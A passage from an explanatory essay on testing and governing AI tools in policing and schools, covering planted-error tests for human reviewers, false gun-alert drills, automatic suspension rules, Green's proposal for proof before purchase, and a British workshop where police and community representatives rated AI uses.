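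Realistic planted errors test reviewers better, but they are dangerous if one is treated as real. The system would have to remove a planted sentence before anyone could file the report, and keep a planted gun alert away from dispatchers. Small tests also give only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's skill. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%.

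A useful drill for a school gun detector would have staff cancel a false alert and measure how long the cancellation takes to reach a patrol officer. Such a drill would probably have exposed Baltimore County's problem if the principal had taken part. The evidence is stronger for scenario training for officers. In Louisville, Kentucky, Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated a course that teaches officers to use distance, cover and conversation to gain time, and found that uses of force fell by about 28% after the training. The course didn't cover AI alerts, but the skills it teaches would help officers responding to a false one. School drills take staff away from other work, and schools should run them without students, who might think the danger was real.

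Published counts would help other buyers only if everyone counted the same way. A useful report would separate alerts that reviewers cancelled from those that reached police, and state how often officers found nothing and how often they drew a weapon. Police forces have been slow to volunteer even basic information. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's public register of algorithmic tools held only two records from police forces as of 2025. Publishing honest counts may also make a force look worse than forces that keep none.

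Automatic suspension rules are hard to design when errors are rare. Suppose a police force has London's numbers, about 170 face alerts a month with one in 200 false, and must suspend the system after three false alerts in any month. Even if the error rate stays the same, there is about an even chance that the force would have to suspend the system at least once within a year. If the error rate triples, the chance of suspension in any given month is still slightly less than even. A longer counting period would make needless suspensions rarer but leave a faulty system running for longer.

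The rule must also specify which errors count. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned. Jorgensen and colleagues explain that at a threshold that prevented false matches of Black people, the system was more likely to identify wanted people if they were Black. A limit based only on false alerts wouldn't have revealed this disparity.

### Proof before purchase

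Green would require the agency to justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the software is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual judgement. Experiments would then have to show that people can oversee the software and make better decisions with it. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because those tests are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job.

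Few systems would pass a stricter test that required the tool and reviewer together to outperform either one alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

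For arrests, the relevant comparison is between an officer who uses the software and one who doesn't, since police can't leave the decision to software. Testing the software alone is still worthwhile, because if it does better without a reviewer, the force shouldn't describe the reviewer as a safeguard.

A school district could test much of this before signing a contract. Its own staff could review staged clips of replica guns, umbrellas and crisp packets, mixed into an ordinary shift. The district would learn how many guns the staff dismissed, how many harmless objects they passed on as guns, and whether cancellations reached everyone. It wouldn't learn whether the detector prevents deaths, because school shootings are too rare for a trial. Even when staff correctly confirm a gun, the warning may come too late to help.

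Vendors can fairly object that a strict standard would keep out some useful tools along with the bad ones. But a district that declines a detector can spend the money on something else, such as staff or better locks, so the detector has to be better than those alternatives too. The cost of testing is a more serious problem for a police force with twenty officers. Several forces could share one evaluation if each then tested and kept monitoring its own procedures. Green notes that judges' use of risk scores has changed over time, so a good result at the start may not last.

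Green would then put the agency's evidence to a public vote or an elected body. Since 2018, departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval. Councillors may understand the evidence no better than police do, but voters can remove them from office. This addresses Elish's and Vagle's concerns better than requiring an officer's signature, because it holds the people who chose the system accountable.

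Green would ban some tools outright rather than require the tests. He supports bans on police facial recognition and predictive policing, arguing that greater accuracy wouldn't remove the injustice. This argument doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform. Better evidence might reassure people who worry about wrongful arrests, but people who object to police being able to identify every face in a crowd would find a more accurate system more troubling.

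### What police and community representatives accepted

At a one-day workshop in Britain, Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics where they would draw such lines. In small mixed groups, the participants discussed 13 uses of AI with a focus on racial bias, and rated each as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

Every group that rated software for predicting reoffending called it unacceptable. Participants objected to the idea itself and to biased data, and asked whether the predictions would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work.

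Two other uses had an average rating above medium risk, but the groups disagreed about them. Three of the five groups found it unacceptable for AI to advise on whether to continue an investigation, and two rejected using it to predict who would become a victim. The researchers describe all three uses as rejected outright, which overstates the agreement on these two.

Live facial recognition and crime hotspot maps, which Green would ban, both got a medium rating from every group that rated them. Participants accepted live facial recognition only for serious crime, and only if both the watchlist and the software were checked for bias and police were open about where they used it and what resulted. They liked the idea of planning patrols with maps but objected to relying on arrest records and treating more arrests as success.

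The participants were wary of human review as a remedy. When they discussed recruitment software, they worried that people propose a human in the loop without explaining how it would work. One group asked about automatic transcription, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" The participants were more comfortable with tools that gave officers information than with tools that might in effect decide for them.

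The workshop doesn't show that the British public accepts these tools. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so people who refuse to work with police were largely absent. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as support for adopting a technology would be a misuse of it. They also warn against applying the ratings in other countries, because most British officers don't routinely carry guns. People who accept the risk of a mistaken stop by an unarmed officer might not accept it if the officer could arrive with a gun drawn.
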